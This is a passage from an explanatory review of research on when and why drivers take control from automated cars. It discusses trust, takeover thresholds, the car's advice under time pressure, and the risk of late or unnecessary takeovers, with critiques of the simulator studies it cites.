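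The second factor would be how well the car handles these objects. In a practice drive, half of the participants would see the car detect every such object, and the other half would see it miss one in five. The screen would go black before any impact so that nobody sees a person being hit. The driver's task would stay the same, on a straight, dry road with time to brake, and the car would issue no takeover request.

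| What drivers meet | If only harm matters | If only doubt about the car matters | If only the need for a manoeuvre matters | If drivers follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, reliable car | Many takeovers | Few | Same in all four | Few |
| Person, unreliable car | Many | Many | Same in all four | Many |
| Carton, reliable car | Few | Few | Same in all four | Few |
| Carton, unreliable car | Few | Many | Same in all four | Few |

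The researchers could test self-confidence by adding night driving as a third factor, after telling participants that the car's radar works equally well in the dark. Darkness would make the hazard harder for the driver to handle, but not for the car, so under the rule takeovers should fall. If drivers instead took over more whenever a hazard was harder to handle, takeovers would rise.

Before the main drive, participants should also say how many times out of a hundred they think the car would hit the object, how many times they would hit it if they were driving, and how bad each collision would be. Researchers could then apply the rule to each driver and check whether it predicts what that driver does.

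It is hard to make harm matter to participants in a simulator. They could lose $1 for a collision in one condition and $20 in another, with the same scene on the screen. This would vary severity more cleanly than swapping a person for a carton, but it would leave out the reluctance to hit a person, so it would be best to test both the payment and the swap.

Such an experiment would need far more than 22 people. Suppose 10% of drivers take over from the reliable car whether they meet the carton or the person, while 20% take over from the unreliable car when they meet the carton and 50% when they meet the person. Researchers would then need about 52 drivers in each of the four groups, 208 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that harm matters more when the car is unreliable. Having each driver meet both objects would reduce the number, but drivers who had already met the carton might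 treat the person differently.

The truck incident needs its own version, in which the oncoming truck drifts over the centre line. The possible head-on crash would be the same as with a truck that stays in its lane, but the driver would have something to do and a reason to doubt that the car would do it.

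## How does trust affect takeovers, and how do takeovers affect trust?

Drivers with lower trust ratings usually take over more often, as expected if distrust leads to takeovers. But a hazard can lower trust and prompt a takeover at the same moment, so low trust and takeovers may go together without one causing the other. To test whether trust affects takeovers, researchers have to change drivers' trust before the hazard appears and keep the hazard the same.

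### Changing trust before the hazard

In *Introduction Matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) tried to influence trust through what they told people before the drive. One group received an introduction designed to promote trust, and the other received one designed to lower it. The forty participants then rode for 17 minutes in a Level 3 car on a simulated motorway. The drive included two situations where taking over was optional and, between them, one where the driver had to take over to avoid a crash.

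The introductions produced medium-sized differences in rated trust. The trust-promoted group spent less time looking at the road and more time on a side task. In the critical situation, they took 1.15 seconds longer to take over, and six of the 20 hit the obstacle, compared with none of the 20 in the other group. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in collisions about 2% of the time.

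Drivers' beliefs about a car affect whether they can take over when they must, but the evidence on whether they choose to take over is harder to interpret. According to the study's summary, the odds of overruling the automation in the two optional situations were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the group encouraged to trust it. Taken literally, this means trusting drivers took over more, which doesn't fit well with their looking at the road less. The summary may have swapped the groups, or "overrule" may mean ignoring a suggestion to take over. Until this is clear, we can't tell from these figures whether trust makes drivers more or less likely to take over by choice.

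An introduction may also change behavior without changing trust. Some participants who were told that the car had weaknesses may simply have taken this as a hint to watch the road.

The experiments by Becker and colleagues, in which drivers first rode in either a more reliable or a less reliable car, avoid this problem. They are better evidence that low trust causes driver-initiated takeovers, but they aren't conclusive, since an unreliable car may also give people practice in taking over.

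Trust may also affect takeovers through posture. Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, recorded how simulator drivers moved while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance. Drivers who trusted it completely tended to rest their feet far from the pedals, and they intervened later in dangerous situations. Such a driver might decide to brake only after the car has already done so, and a researcher would then record no takeover.

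Britten and colleagues gave no trust questionnaire on their test track, but took the lack of takeovers as a sign that drivers trusted the car. This assumes a link between trust and takeovers, which is what needs testing.

### What a driver learns by leaving the car in control

Ebinger and colleagues describe trust and reliance as a feedback loop. The car's performance affects how much the driver trusts it, and her trust affects how she uses the automation. How she uses it then affects how much of the car's performance she sees. For example, if she brakes before the car does at a zebra crossing, she doesn't find out whether it would have stopped.

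A small difference in trust can therefore grow. In an invented example, two drivers take over at a crossing whenever they think the car has more than a 10% chance of failing. One starts with an estimate of 9%, as if she had seen the car fail at 1 of 11 crossings, and the other starts with 11%, as if he had seen it fail at 1 of 9. The car could handle the next 20 crossings. The first driver lets it, and her estimate falls to 1 in 31, or 3%. The second takes over all 20 times, so his estimate stays at 11%.

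Real drivers are less extreme. A doubtful driver may see the car begin to slow before she brakes, or gain confidence by watching it handle other hazards. Excessive trust can also sustain itself. In the study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, drivers in the trust-promoted group looked at the road less, and a driver who isn't looking won't notice a small error that causes no harm.

There is good evidence that drivers trust an automated car more after watching it succeed. In *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), 31 people rode in a Level 3 car on a simulated motorway while playing Tetris on a tablet. The car overtook other vehicles seven times, and the researchers paused the simulation after each overtake to ask about trust. Among drivers whose car made no errors, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 on a seven-point scale.

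A malfunction interrupted the rise for half of the participants. Midway, the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and was back at 5.74 after the next overtake. In a second study, with 47 people, some participants learned beforehand why such malfunctions happen and practised one. Their trust did not fall significantly during the malfunction, while the other participants' trust dropped from 5.60 to 5.13. A malfunction therefore seems to reduce trust less when the driver expects it.

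The evidence that taking over lowers trust is weaker, and the online study by Sheng and colleagues can't separate this effect from a fall in trust that was already under way. In the first study by Kraus and colleagues, every driver responded to a takeover request early in the drive. Average trust fell from 5.52 before the request to 5.28 during the manual driving that followed, then returned to 5.52 once the car had overtaken again. But drivers also learn from the request that the car has reached a limit, which could lower trust by itself.

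In a cleaner test, the researchers would decide when participants take over. An instructor could ask each participant to drive by hand "for practice" at randomly chosen crossings and to leave the car in control at the others. If trust later rose more among people who had watched the car handle more crossings, the difference could be attributed to what they had seen.

### Ratings that change while choices don't

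Trust and behavior don't always change together, although the loop assumes that a change in trust leads to a change in behavior. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) notes that some earlier studies found strong links between trust and trusting behavior, while others found weak ones.

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) studied both effects over time in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*. In a survey run over Zoom, they showed 42 students 30 short videos per session of a Level 3 car meeting hazards such as a pedestrian, a broken-down truck or a merging vehicle. The car handled all of the first ten hazards for half of the students and none for the other half. Over the next 20 videos, its accuracy was 95%, 80% or 70% (one, four or six failures), and each student did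 one session at each level.

Each video paused for nine seconds before the car responded, and the students said whether they wanted to take over. After seeing the outcome, they could change their answer. From the tenth video on, they also rated their trust after each one.

Average trust over the last 20 videos followed the car's accuracy, and it made no significant difference whether the first ten had shown successes or failures. But students who had started with failures gave first answers that matched the outcome less often, and they changed their answers more often. The car's accuracy made no significant difference to either measure.

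Ayoub and colleagues conclude that the two measures complement each other, but part of the contrast between them comes from how they are constructed. Students rated their trust just after each outcome. Their ratings fell sharply after a failure and recovered after the next success. A student who always gave a 5 after a success and a 2 after a failure would average 4.85 with one failure in 20, 4.4 with four and 4.1 with six, even if she had learned nothing about how reliable the car is.

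The choice score measures how often a student's first answer matched the outcome, meaning they left the car in control when it coped or took over when it failed. A student who never took over would match 95%, 80% or 70% of the time, depending on the car's accuracy. One who took over at random in half of the videos would match half of the time at every accuracy. The score can therefore stay the same as the car gets worse even if how often people take over changes a lot. The researchers also added bad weather, such as fog or snow, to the failures but to only three of the successful scenarios, so students could partly guess the outcome from the weather.

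The effect of the first ten videos is more convincing. At 95% accuracy, the right choice was nearly always to leave the car in control, and students who had started with successes made that choice more often (p = 0.03). The early failures seem to have made the other students keep choosing to take over, even though their trust ratings had adjusted within about four videos. The students only stated whether they would take over and were not driving.

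*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports a different mismatch, in an experiment with an on-board assistant. When drivers had to ask the assistant for information, they complied with fewer takeover requests if the information was 67% accurate than if it was always right, but their rated trust did not change. Together with the Zoom survey, this suggests that trust ratings can't substitute for takeover counts and can mislead in either direction.

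### Three equations and three thresholds

Drivers may differ in how much trust they need to let the car keep driving. Suppose one driver rates her trust at 50 out of 100 and takes over when it falls below 40, while another rates hers at 65 and takes over below 70. Only the second driver takes over, although she trusts the car more. A study comparing the two would link higher trust to takeovers, even though each driver takes over when her own trust falls too low.

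Jeevanandam and Jain built a model with a separate set of thresholds for each driver and fitted it to 16 people aged 19 to 31, who drove a set route through a simulated city. The car had Level 3 automation, which participants could switch on and off as they liked, but the researchers told them to pay attention and be ready to take control. They also promised participants $5 for a trip without accidents or traffic violations, though everyone received the money. On some stretches, construction zones with animated workers forced traffic into the left lane. Participants didn't know that the automation would never fail.

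At red lights and stop signs, the simulation paused and participants rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100. The model rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and updates each of them once a second:

next trust = *a* × present trust + *b* × *d* + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form, each with its own *a*, *b* and *c*. In each equation, *a* determines how much of the present value carries over, *b* is the effect of a construction zone, and *c* determines the level the rating returns to on an ordinary road.

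The automation stays on if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. A driver therefore takes over only when trust is low, perceived risk is high and workload is low. The workload condition reflects the idea that a busy driver is glad to leave the driving to the car.

A hypothetical driver enters a construction zone that lasts 30 seconds. Her thresholds are 0.6 for trust, 0.35 for risk and 0.6 for workload. For trust, *a* is 0.99, *b* is −0.006 and *c* is 0.007. For risk, *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.95, 0.015 and 0.01, and for workload they are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.015. After one second in the zone, her trust falls from 0.7 to 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.006 + 0.007 = 0.694.

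| Time | Trust | Perceived risk | Workload | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s, enters the zone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | On |
| 14 s | 0.62 | 0.354 | 0.40 | On |
| 19 s | 0.596 | 0.39 | 0.42 | Off, she takes over |
| 30 s, leaves the zone | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.46 | Off |
| 39 s | 0.56 | 0.349 | 0.40 | On again |

The driver's perceived risk passes its threshold after 14 seconds, but she doesn't take over until 19 seconds, when her trust has also fallen below its threshold. After the zone, she switches the automation back on as soon as her perceived risk is low again, although her trust stays below its threshold for another 36 seconds. Because trust changes more slowly than perceived risk, with these thresholds it determines when she takes over, while perceived risk determines when she hands control back.

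With the invented values above, half of a change in perceived risk wears off in about 14 seconds, and half of a change in trust in about 69 seconds. Jeevanandam and Jain found a similar difference in real drivers. Among the nine whose ratings the model reproduced well, perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest. In the fitted equations, construction zones on average lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload, although the car handled them without error.

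In the fitted model, trust was the only rating that ever crossed its threshold for six drivers. For three drivers it was perceived risk, for two it was trust and perceived risk, and for one it was trust and workload. This doesn't show that trust caused the takeovers, because the same signal, the construction zone, drives the equations for all three ratings. Trust therefore falls as risk rises, and the model can often be fitted with either one as the reason a driver took over. Anything else that changes at roadworks, such as a wish to merge early, would fit just as well.

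The model also leaves out how takeovers affect trust. Its equations are the same whether the automation is on or off, so a driver who watches the car pass the workers gains no more trust than one who steers past them herself. The equations that Sheng and colleagues used are more realistic in this respect because they treat the two cases separately. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to test a version that does this.

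### What a constant guess would score

For 9 of the 16 drivers, the model reproduced all three ratings with a typical error of at most 10 points out of 100. For 13 of the 16, it got the automation's state (on or off) right more than 80% of the time.

High accuracy is easy to reach for a driver who keeps the automation on for 85% of the drive, because always predicting "on" would be right 85% of the time without predicting a single takeover. Jeevanandam and Jain don't report this baseline, though their results contain part of it. For four drivers, no rating crossed a threshold in the fitted model, so the model made the same prediction throughout. Its accuracy for these drivers was 100%, 100%, 89.8% and 51.5%. Three of the 13 successes are therefore cases in which the model predicted no switch.

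For the other ten, the model may have done better than a constant guess, but we can't tell by how much without knowing how long each driver used the automation. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, and the options always include thresholds that are never crossed, which produce a constant guess. A good search should therefore never do worse than the constant guess on the data it was fitted to.

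To test the model on unseen data, the researchers took the seven drivers whom it had fitted well on both counts, refitted it to the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four drivers (100%, 87.6%, 81.9% and 81.8%) and 67.1%, 40.7% and 36.1% for the others. For the last two, the model was wrong more often than right, so one of the two constant predictions, "always on" or "always off", would have been more accurate. The average over the seven was about 71%.

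In the most encouraging result, the model used about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings from one of the four drivers to predict all three takeovers that driver made in the second half, which a constant guess can't do. It would be better to score a model on how many takeovers it predicts to within a few seconds, and how many it predicts that never happen, than on the share of seconds it gets right.

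### Why the order of incidents may matter

If trust changes slowly, a scare early in the trip can still affect the driver at the next hazard, after her sense of danger has returned to normal. The loop between trust and takeovers would strengthen this effect. A driver who takes over at an early pedestrian doesn't see that the car would have stopped, so she reaches the obstacle with less trust than a driver who has watched the car stop by itself. This could explain why the Virginia drivers who met the pedestrian first took over more often.

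In experiments with automation failures, the order of events had no clear effect on trust ratings. Ebinger and colleagues, who found that the timing of a failure made no clear difference, also explain why earlier studies of other kinds of automation disagreed. One study asked about trust after the task and found late failures more damaging, probably because people remembered the most recent events best. Another added up ratings given during the task and found early failures more damaging, but Ebinger and colleagues suspect that it ended too soon to record the low ratings that follow a late failure.

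Kraus and colleagues likewise found no difference in trust at the last overtake between drivers who had and hadn't met a malfunction. But trust fell again after a second takeover request at the end of the drive and had not recovered by the final rating. The researchers leave open whether repeated requests do lasting damage to trust or it would have recovered with more time.

Drivers in both experiments generally went back to the automation after a failure, so they saw it working again. Kraus and colleagues point out that trust also recovered in simulated factories if the fault hadn't put people off using the machine. A driver who takes over at every pedestrian after one bad experience may not regain trust in the same way. The students who had watched ten failures over Zoom took longer to change their choices than their ratings, which is consistent with this. But they saw every outcome whatever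 they answered, so something other than missing evidence must have kept them cautious.

### Confident, skeptical and changeable drivers

The same drive can raise one person's trust and leave another's unchanged. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, had people watch a recorded drive through ten intersections in a Level 2 car and press the spacebar if they wanted to take over. At some intersections the car braked late and hard. The researchers grouped 138 participants by how their trust changed, classing 102 as "confident" and 36 as "skeptical". The skeptics started with less trust, lost it faster when the car braked late, and trusted the car less afterwards, even at intersections where they left it in control.

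Separate models for the confident group and the skeptics predicted takeovers better than one model for everybody. The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted takeovers that happened with the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted. The general model scored 0.42, the confident group's model 0.47 and the skeptics' model 0.65. Splitting people by age, gender or driving style either barely improved the predictions or made them worse.

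If the skeptics took over at half of the intersections, a model that always predicted a takeover would score 0.67 for them. Liu and colleagues don't say how often each group took over, so the skeptics' higher score may only mean that they took over often. The researchers also sorted people using ratings from the whole drive, including those given at takeovers, and then predicted behavior on that same drive. In a real car, a new driver would have to be classified after a few intersections.

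In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) found three patterns of trust among 70 students in a simulator. The 31 "believers" came to trust the car more during the drive, and the 16 "disbelievers" trusted it little throughout. The trust of the 23 "oscillators" rose and fell with the latest event, although they had reported the most trust in self-driving cars beforehand. High trust reported before the drive therefore did not predict steady trust during it.

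The disbelievers were also more likely to say that they tend to find fault with others. The car gave some students false alarms and missed hazards for others, which also affected whether they trusted it. But guessing a student's group from the version they drove was right only 60% of the time, compared with 44% for always guessing "believer". Because the students were responding to takeover requests, the groups show who trusts a car but not who would take over unasked.

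## How do warnings and time pressure affect the decision and its outcome?

In the Virginia experiment, an alarm and a message identified the incident before every choice, so drivers never had to spot a hazard themselves. On an ordinary road, a driver may get no warning, or only a second or two of warning. She may then make a worse choice than she would if calm, and even a good choice can end in a crash if she has too little time to carry it out.

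### What the car's advice is worth

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied a car that recommends what to do rather than only sounding an alarm. They first had 315 people in China read about three tasks and rate what they would gain or lose in each. In the riskiest task, the car reaches an intersection where another vehicle may be hidden in the driver's blind spot, and it advises either avoiding a collision or driving on. The first option may prevent a crash, while the second saves time if nothing is coming. The other tasks were overtaking a slow vehicle and choosing between a shorter and a longer route.

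Participants rated every combination of advice and choice from −10 to 10, assuming the advice was right. The ends of the scale stood for extremes such as causing a death or saving a life. In the collision task, when the car advised avoiding, doing so was rated 5.57 on average and driving on was rated −3.96. When the car advised driving on, doing so was rated 2.77 and avoiding was rated 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues built two measures from these ratings. The *actual achieved gain* of a choice is its average value, allowing for the chance that the advice is wrong. The *optimal perceived gain* is the highest average value of any available choice. If the car is right 90% of the time and advises driving on, a driver who does so achieves 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10, since one time in ten there is a vehicle coming. A driver who avoids anyway achieves 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78. The optimal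 perceived gain is 2.10, and the second driver falls 63% short of it.

The same calculation gives these values at the three levels of accuracy that the researchers went on to test:

| Car's advice | Accuracy | Value of avoiding | Value of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 60% | 3.44 | −1.27 |
| Avoid | 90% | 5.04 | −3.29 |
| Avoid | 99% | 5.52 | −3.89 |
| Drive on | 60% | 2.38 | 0.08 |
| Drive on | 90% | 0.78 | 2.10 |
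| Drive on | 99% | 0.30 | 2.70 |

By these ratings, avoiding is always the better choice when the car's advice is to avoid. When its advice is to drive on, driving on is better only if the car is right more than about 79% of the time. If the car is right only 60% of the time, the driver does best to avoid whatever the advice.

### With and without time to think

Next, 54 people made these choices in a simulator shown on a desktop monitor. A voice told them that the system was right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time. The car then drove itself for up to a minute before the voice described the task and gave its advice. The screen froze until the participant pressed one of two keys to choose.

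With no time limit, participants took 3.5 seconds on average, and their gain was 15.4% below the optimum. They followed the advice more often when it was more accurate, but always at a rate below its stated accuracy. When that accuracy was 90% or higher, following the advice every time would have scored best in all three tasks, but participants still sometimes went against it.

Another 54 people had to choose within 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds of hearing advice that the voice described as 90% accurate. Their gain fell short of the optimum by 48.8%, 38.4% and 24.4% respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choices approach the optimum when people have more than 3.5 seconds, but that is just how long unhurried people took. The longest limit they tested was 2.5 seconds, so extra time might stop helping before or after 3.5 seconds.

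According to the paper's introduction, people under time pressure kept avoiding collisions whatever the car recommended. But in the detailed results, people in the collision task followed the advice more often when they had less time, and they became more cautious only in overtaking and route choice. The car recommended each option equally often, so someone who always avoided collisions would follow exactly half of its advice. The increase therefore suggests that at least some people did whatever the voice had just told them. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear".

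The loss from being cautious also depends on the task. With 90% accurate advice, someone who avoids every possible collision loses 18% of the optimal gain, but someone who never overtakes loses 85%. Being cautious under time pressure sacrifices the least gain in the collision task, which is the closest to a takeover at a pedestrian.

This caution may not be a mistake there. The average rating for driving into a possible collision was −3.96, on a scale where −10 could mean causing a death. If a crash were about 4.3 times as bad as that, or roughly −17, and the other ratings stayed the same, avoiding every time would be the best policy even with 90% accurate advice. Zhang and colleagues call some of this caution irrational, but that judgement depends on a scale that can't represent a crash that bad.

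Two features of the set-up limit how far the results apply to driving. Pressing a key is much quicker and easier than steering or braking, so a real driver with half a second would probably do worse. The researchers also hid the outcome of every choice, so participants never saw a collision and could not learn whether the advice was any good, even though half of it was wrong in the timed drives. Participants were choosing between described dangers and knew that their choices had no consequences.

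Even so, the time limits are realistic, since the driver at the zebra crossing in the opening example had only about 1.1 seconds to decide. Without time pressure, Zhang and colleagues' participants needed three times as long, even though they already knew what the hazard was.

### Alarms for the hard choices only

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve hurried choices by playing three short beeps before the car's advice. Eight students each made 12 choices without beeps, 12 with beeps every time, and 12 with beeps only where the earlier data predicted poor choices. Those were overtaking and route decisions with at most 1.5 seconds to decide, where people tended to follow the car's advice blindly.

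The students achieved 29.0% of the optimal gain without beeps, 40.5% with constant beeps and 79.0% with selective ones. Their choices were correct more often with selective beeps than with constant ones, but the difference of 4.3% is negligible for eight people. The beeps lasted about a second, so they may have helped partly by giving notice that a decision was coming. One student said that continual beeping made people indifferent to it.

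In a pilot with four people, researchers tested a combination of pictures and sound matched to the urgency of the choice. The gain was 79.4% of the optimum with this display and 35.0% with no display. The sample is so small that the result can show only that the idea is worth testing in a larger study.

No experiment described so far has compared how likely drivers are to take over for the same pedestrian with and without an alarm. The Virginia team's earlier study found higher trust with alarms, which would suggest fewer takeovers, but an alarm also alerts an inattentive driver to something that needs a reaction.

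### When nothing warns the driver

Without a warning, the driver has to notice both the hazard and the car's mistake. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested this with 32 drivers in a moving-base simulator. The researchers first drove real cars with Volkswagen's and Tesla's Level 2 systems on a winding country road, then reproduced in the simulator how such a car can cross the centre line in a tight bend. The system may use no more than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so it can follow a bend with a radius of 190 metres only at speeds up to about 86 km/h.

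After almost 9 km of faultless driving, the simulated car reached a bend and drifted out of its lane towards an oncoming vehicle 2.75 seconds away. All 31 drivers who were using the system crossed into the oncoming lane. The 32nd driver had little confidence in such systems and was already steering by hand. The car displayed "Take over steering immediately!" 0.35 seconds after it crossed the line, when the drivers had already seen the problem.

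Once the car touched the centre line, drivers needed 0.37 seconds on average to start moving their hands and 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin to steer. Turning the wheel fully took another 0.65 seconds. On average they spent 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane. Of the 31 drivers, 29 had their hands off the wheel, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time. Drivers with experience of such systems, who had also read about the systems' limits before the drive, did no better than novices.

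Every driver who was relying on the system took over, but all of them did so too late to stay in the lane. Paula and colleagues conclude that people are generally unsuited to monitoring such a system. However, there was little to notice until the car reached the line, so the test shows only that people can't correct an error quickly enough when it isn't visible until it is already dangerous.

In the other test, the car mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle and braked hard with a truck close behind. The driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator, the opposite of the usual reaction. Of the 32 drivers, 25 failed to do so before the car stopped. Nine didn't move their foot, seven pressed the brake, and nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it. Half of the 32 drivers had read an information sheet explaining how to override the braking, but it made no clear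 difference.

A collision warning sounded as the braking began, and most drivers gave a warning as their reason for intervening. The seven drivers who overrode the braking took about 1.9 seconds to do so. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared slows by about 34 km/h in that time. Paula and colleagues suggest these drivers may first have searched the road for the reason for the warning, but say only a larger study could confirm this. If they are right, a warning can delay a driver's response when the car's sensing is wrong.

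Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) varied how serious the failure was in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Their simulated car began to steer slightly wrongly in a bend, and drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers described each failure by how long the car would take to reach the road edge if nobody acted. Subtracting the driver's reaction time gives the time left at takeover. If the car would reach the edge in 4.7 seconds and the driver reacts after 1.7, she has 3 seconds left to correct it.

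Drivers reacted later to milder failures, and their reaction times varied more. Listening for target letters at the same time also affected their reactions. Because reaction times vary, a system that is safe for the average driver can still be unsafe for many, and the model that Mole and colleagues fitted to the data predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Drivers on the road would probably do worse, because the participants met a steering error on every 15-second trial and knew they had to catch it.

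### Why a takeover can still end in a crash

Plenty of warning doesn't guarantee a good takeover either. In *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), 113 drivers read a text while their Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car, and a takeover request came eight seconds before the drivers would reach it. Two faster cars were approaching in the only free lane.

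Fifty drivers (44%) crashed, mostly into the first of the fast cars. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 244 metres in eight seconds, and even a gentle stop takes about 133 metres, so a driver who braked within 3.6 seconds would have stopped in time. Most of the crashes happened because drivers chose to change lanes without knowing what was in the other lane. Of the 63 who avoided a crash, 41 slowed sharply or stopped and let both cars pass.

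Schnebelen and colleagues adapted a scenario in which 59% of an earlier group had crashed, to separate good takeovers from bad ones, so the 44% is not an estimate of what would happen on a motorway. Drivers who crashed also remembered less about the vehicles around them at the moment of the request. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results, since a driver needs time to work out what to do even after she knows that she must act.

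Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, measured the same delay in two parts. Thirty drivers each went through 18 takeovers while following another vehicle at 80 km/h. After the request, they pressed the button for manual driving in about 3.1 seconds, however hard the vehicle ahead was braking. They then took between 2.7 and 5.3 seconds on average to use the pedals or turn the wheel, and were quickest when the vehicle braked hardest. They seem to have accepted control first and then worked out what to do.

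The vehicle ahead braked in 360 of the takeovers, and 12 of these ended in a rear-end collision. Peng and colleagues classed a takeover as high-risk if the car came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. The odds of a high-risk takeover were about a fifth as high with a four-second gap to the vehicle ahead as with a two-second gap. Harder braking by the vehicle ahead nearly tripled the odds. Drivers whose first response was to brake had much lower odds than those who steered or accelerated.

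Light fog made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the many takeovers Ebinger and colleagues saw in heavy rain. But drivers in the fog could see for 140 metres, and the vehicle ahead was never more than about 90 metres away, so the fog hid nothing they needed to see. Thick fog might have made the takeovers more dangerous.

In Li, Xuan and Li (2023), *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, 40 drivers had three or five seconds to avoid a vehicle lying across two lanes of a motorway.

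| | Five seconds, light traffic | Three seconds, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 1.10 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to pass the obstacle and return to the lane | 6.9 s | 9.7 s |
| Time from then until the automation was on again | 2.9 s | 7.2 s |
| Steering corrections per minute while passing | 8.9 | 14.6 |

Faster reactions went with rougher and longer manoeuvres, so reaction time alone would have made takeovers in the hardest situation look the best. The drivers were also slower to hand control back afterwards, although they had been told to do so at once. Li and colleagues suggest that the scare had reduced the drivers' trust. The study has no crash data because the researchers ended any run with a collision and deleted its data, which probably makes the hardest condition look better than it was.

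In their review, Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeovers from earlier studies, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds but the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, so a car that allows only the average time gives the slowest drivers too little. More time generally helps, but if a request comes very early, the driver may see no reason for it and ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a margin.

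Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point out that reaction time and whether the driver's eyes were on the road only weakly predict how well she controls the car in the first seconds after taking over. They cite a model for sorting good from bad control within three seconds that reached an F1 score of only 64%. Their own model estimates how poorly a driver judges distances, how strongly she reacts to looming objects and how long her actions lag, and it updates these estimates as she drives. With data from 41 drivers at a surprise work zone, it flagged dangerous takeovers earlier than versions that did not update.

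### Most takeovers where there is least time

In the studies by Becker and colleagues, drivers took over more often when the gap to the vehicle ahead was short. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, a short gap also made takeovers much more dangerous. A short gap thus prompts people to take over but leaves them less time to do it well. The same may be true of pedestrians. The pedestrian incident drew the most takeovers in the Virginia experiment, and a person who steps off the kerb on a real street may leave a driver only a second or two.

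The comparison is limited because Peng and colleagues' drivers had to take over, as the car would not have handled the situation. Nobody has shown that drivers who choose to step in at a short gap do worse than the car would have done. Many drivers also don't step in when time is very short, and most didn't when another vehicle cut in close ahead.

### Takeovers that the car did not need

Even a clumsy takeover may be better than none when the car is about to fail. Paula and colleagues' drivers would have hit the oncoming vehicle head-on if they had not taken over. But when the car can handle the situation itself, taking over cannot make the outcome safer and may make it less safe. The car could have handled the situation in every takeover in the Virginia experiment, and in those at the hazards in Ma and Zhang's.

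An unnecessary takeover can turn a safe stop into a collision. In an invented example, a car is braking gently from 50 km/h and will stop two metres short of a zebra crossing. After two seconds it has slowed to about 25 km/h and is almost nine metres from the crossing. The driver then presses a button to take over, which ends the car's braking, and the car rolls nearly seven metres in the second she needs to get her foot on the pedal. Even with an emergency stop, she reaches the crossing at about 15 km/h. Designers can prevent this by letting the brake pedal trigger the takeover, as Sun and colleagues did, or by keeping the car braking until the driver brakes.

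Whether frequent takeovers reduce collisions depends on how often the car would fail and how often drivers hit someone after taking over. Suppose a car would hit 1 pedestrian in 1,000 if nobody intervened, and drivers take over at 600 of the 1,000 without being able to tell when it will fail. If they hit a pedestrian in 1 of every 2,000 takeovers, the expected number of collisions falls from 1 to 0.7. If they are hurried and hit a pedestrian in 1 of every 500, it rises to 1.6. As cars improve, frequent takeovers will keep reducing collisions only if drivers also make fewer mistakes when they take over.

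These rates are invented because experiments have rarely measured how well people drive after choosing to take over. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* notes that most research concerns critical situations, although drivers will often take over when nothing is urgent, for instance to change lanes. A virtual-reality study, *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), found that the car's movements and drivers' responses varied more in voluntary takeovers than in mandatory ones. Some of that variety is harmless, since a driver who is not rushed can take over in many ways. Roche and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a driver who mistrusts the car grabs the wheel in the middle of a sharp lane change. She then has little time and must handle strong sideways forces caused by the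 car's manoeuvre.

Drivers often can't tell in advance which kind of takeover they are making, so braking for a pedestrian may be reasonable even when it turns out to have been unnecessary. An alarm would help most if it indicated what the car was about to do as well as what it had detected. A driver who knew the car was going to brake could wait. If the car reliably announced every pedestrian it detected, a driver who saw someone at the kerb and heard no alarm would know to brake at once. But such a car would sound its alarm very often in a busy town, and drivers might start ignoring it.

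## Do drivers take over in the same situations on real roads?

On real roads, drivers often take over to leave a motorway, change speed or do something the system can't, and much less often because of a danger ahead. Studies of production cars rarely count pedestrians, obstructions and trucks as separate causes, so their data can't confirm or refute the Virginia ranking. The data do show which parts of the simulator experiments resemble everyday driving.

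### Takeovers on the motorway

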